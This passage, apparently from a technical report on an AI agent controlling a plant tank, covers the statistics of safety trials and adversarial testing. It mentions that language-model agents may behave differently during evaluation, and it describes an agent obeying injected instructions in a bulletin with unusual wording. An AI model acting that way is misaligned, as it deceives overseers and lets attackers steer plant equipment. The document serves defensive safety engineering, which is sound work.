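A test of 30,000 decisions takes about 104 days at one decision every five minutes. At that pace, the agent makes about 105,000 decisions a year. A failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean ten or eleven bad commands a year, but the earlier layer-of-protection calculation was based on one every ten years.

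| Decisions without a failure | Duration | 95% upper bound on bad commands |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10 days | About 105 a year |
| 30,000 | 104 days | About 10.5 a year |
| 3.15 million | 30 years | One in ten years |

No plant will run a 30-year trial before it uses an agent, so the tank's safety has to depend mainly on the gate and the independent trip. A shorter trial can provide evidence that the agent won't trigger them too often.

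The decisions are also unlikely to be independent. The tank's level, flows and equipment change little in five minutes, so the agent makes almost the same decision again. If each hour of operation provided only one independent test, 30,000 decisions would count as 2,500, and the upper bound would rise to about one in 830. Testing 20 identical tanks at once would collect decisions faster, but a fault in the shared model could affect them all.

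Rare conditions may not occur during the trial. If the outlet pump fails once a year on average, about three out of four trials lasting 104 days will contain no pump failure. Engineers will also learn little about frozen pipes from a summer trial. They should test such cases deliberately in a simulator and report the results separately, because mixing a few hard cases with thousands of easy ones would hide failures on the hard ones.

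The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that language-model agents may behave differently during evaluation. Monitoring therefore has to continue after the trial, with the same definition of failure.

### Why the result doesn't apply to an attacker

The calculation assumes that future decisions will resemble those in the trial, but an attacker can choose situations that don't. An agent might handle every ordinary bulletin correctly but obey instructions in one unusual wording that no honest manufacturer would use. It could pass the 30,000-decision trial and still fail every time an attacker used that wording. If nobody attacked the agent during the trial, the result puts no useful limit on how often attacks would succeed.

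In adversarial tests, testers look for these weaknesses in an isolated copy of the agent and its gate, connected to a simulated tank. They forge documents, supply false readings and impersonate operators, changing their approach after each failure. They should report what access they had, how many attempts they made and whether another layer stopped the harmful request.

Misra and colleagues recommend that future versions of ADMITBench include a separate set of adversarial cases covering conflicting or outdated evidence, plant states near a limit, ambiguous procedures and actions beyond the agent's authority. A fixed set makes it easier to compare agents, but developers can train their systems to pass it, so a plant also needs testers who adapt their cases.

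Each successful attack gives engineers a specific weakness to fix and retest. If every attack fails, the test shows only that these testers failed with the time and access they had. Their attempts aren't a random sample of what later attackers will try, so even 30,000 failed attacks wouldn't justify claiming that at most one in 10,000 later attacks will succeed.

The plant should therefore set the agent's permissions assuming that an attack will eventually succeed. The narrow limits at the tank prevent a hijacked agent from setting the inflow above 0.045. While the outlet pump is running, the operator would still have 33 minutes between the alarm and the trip.
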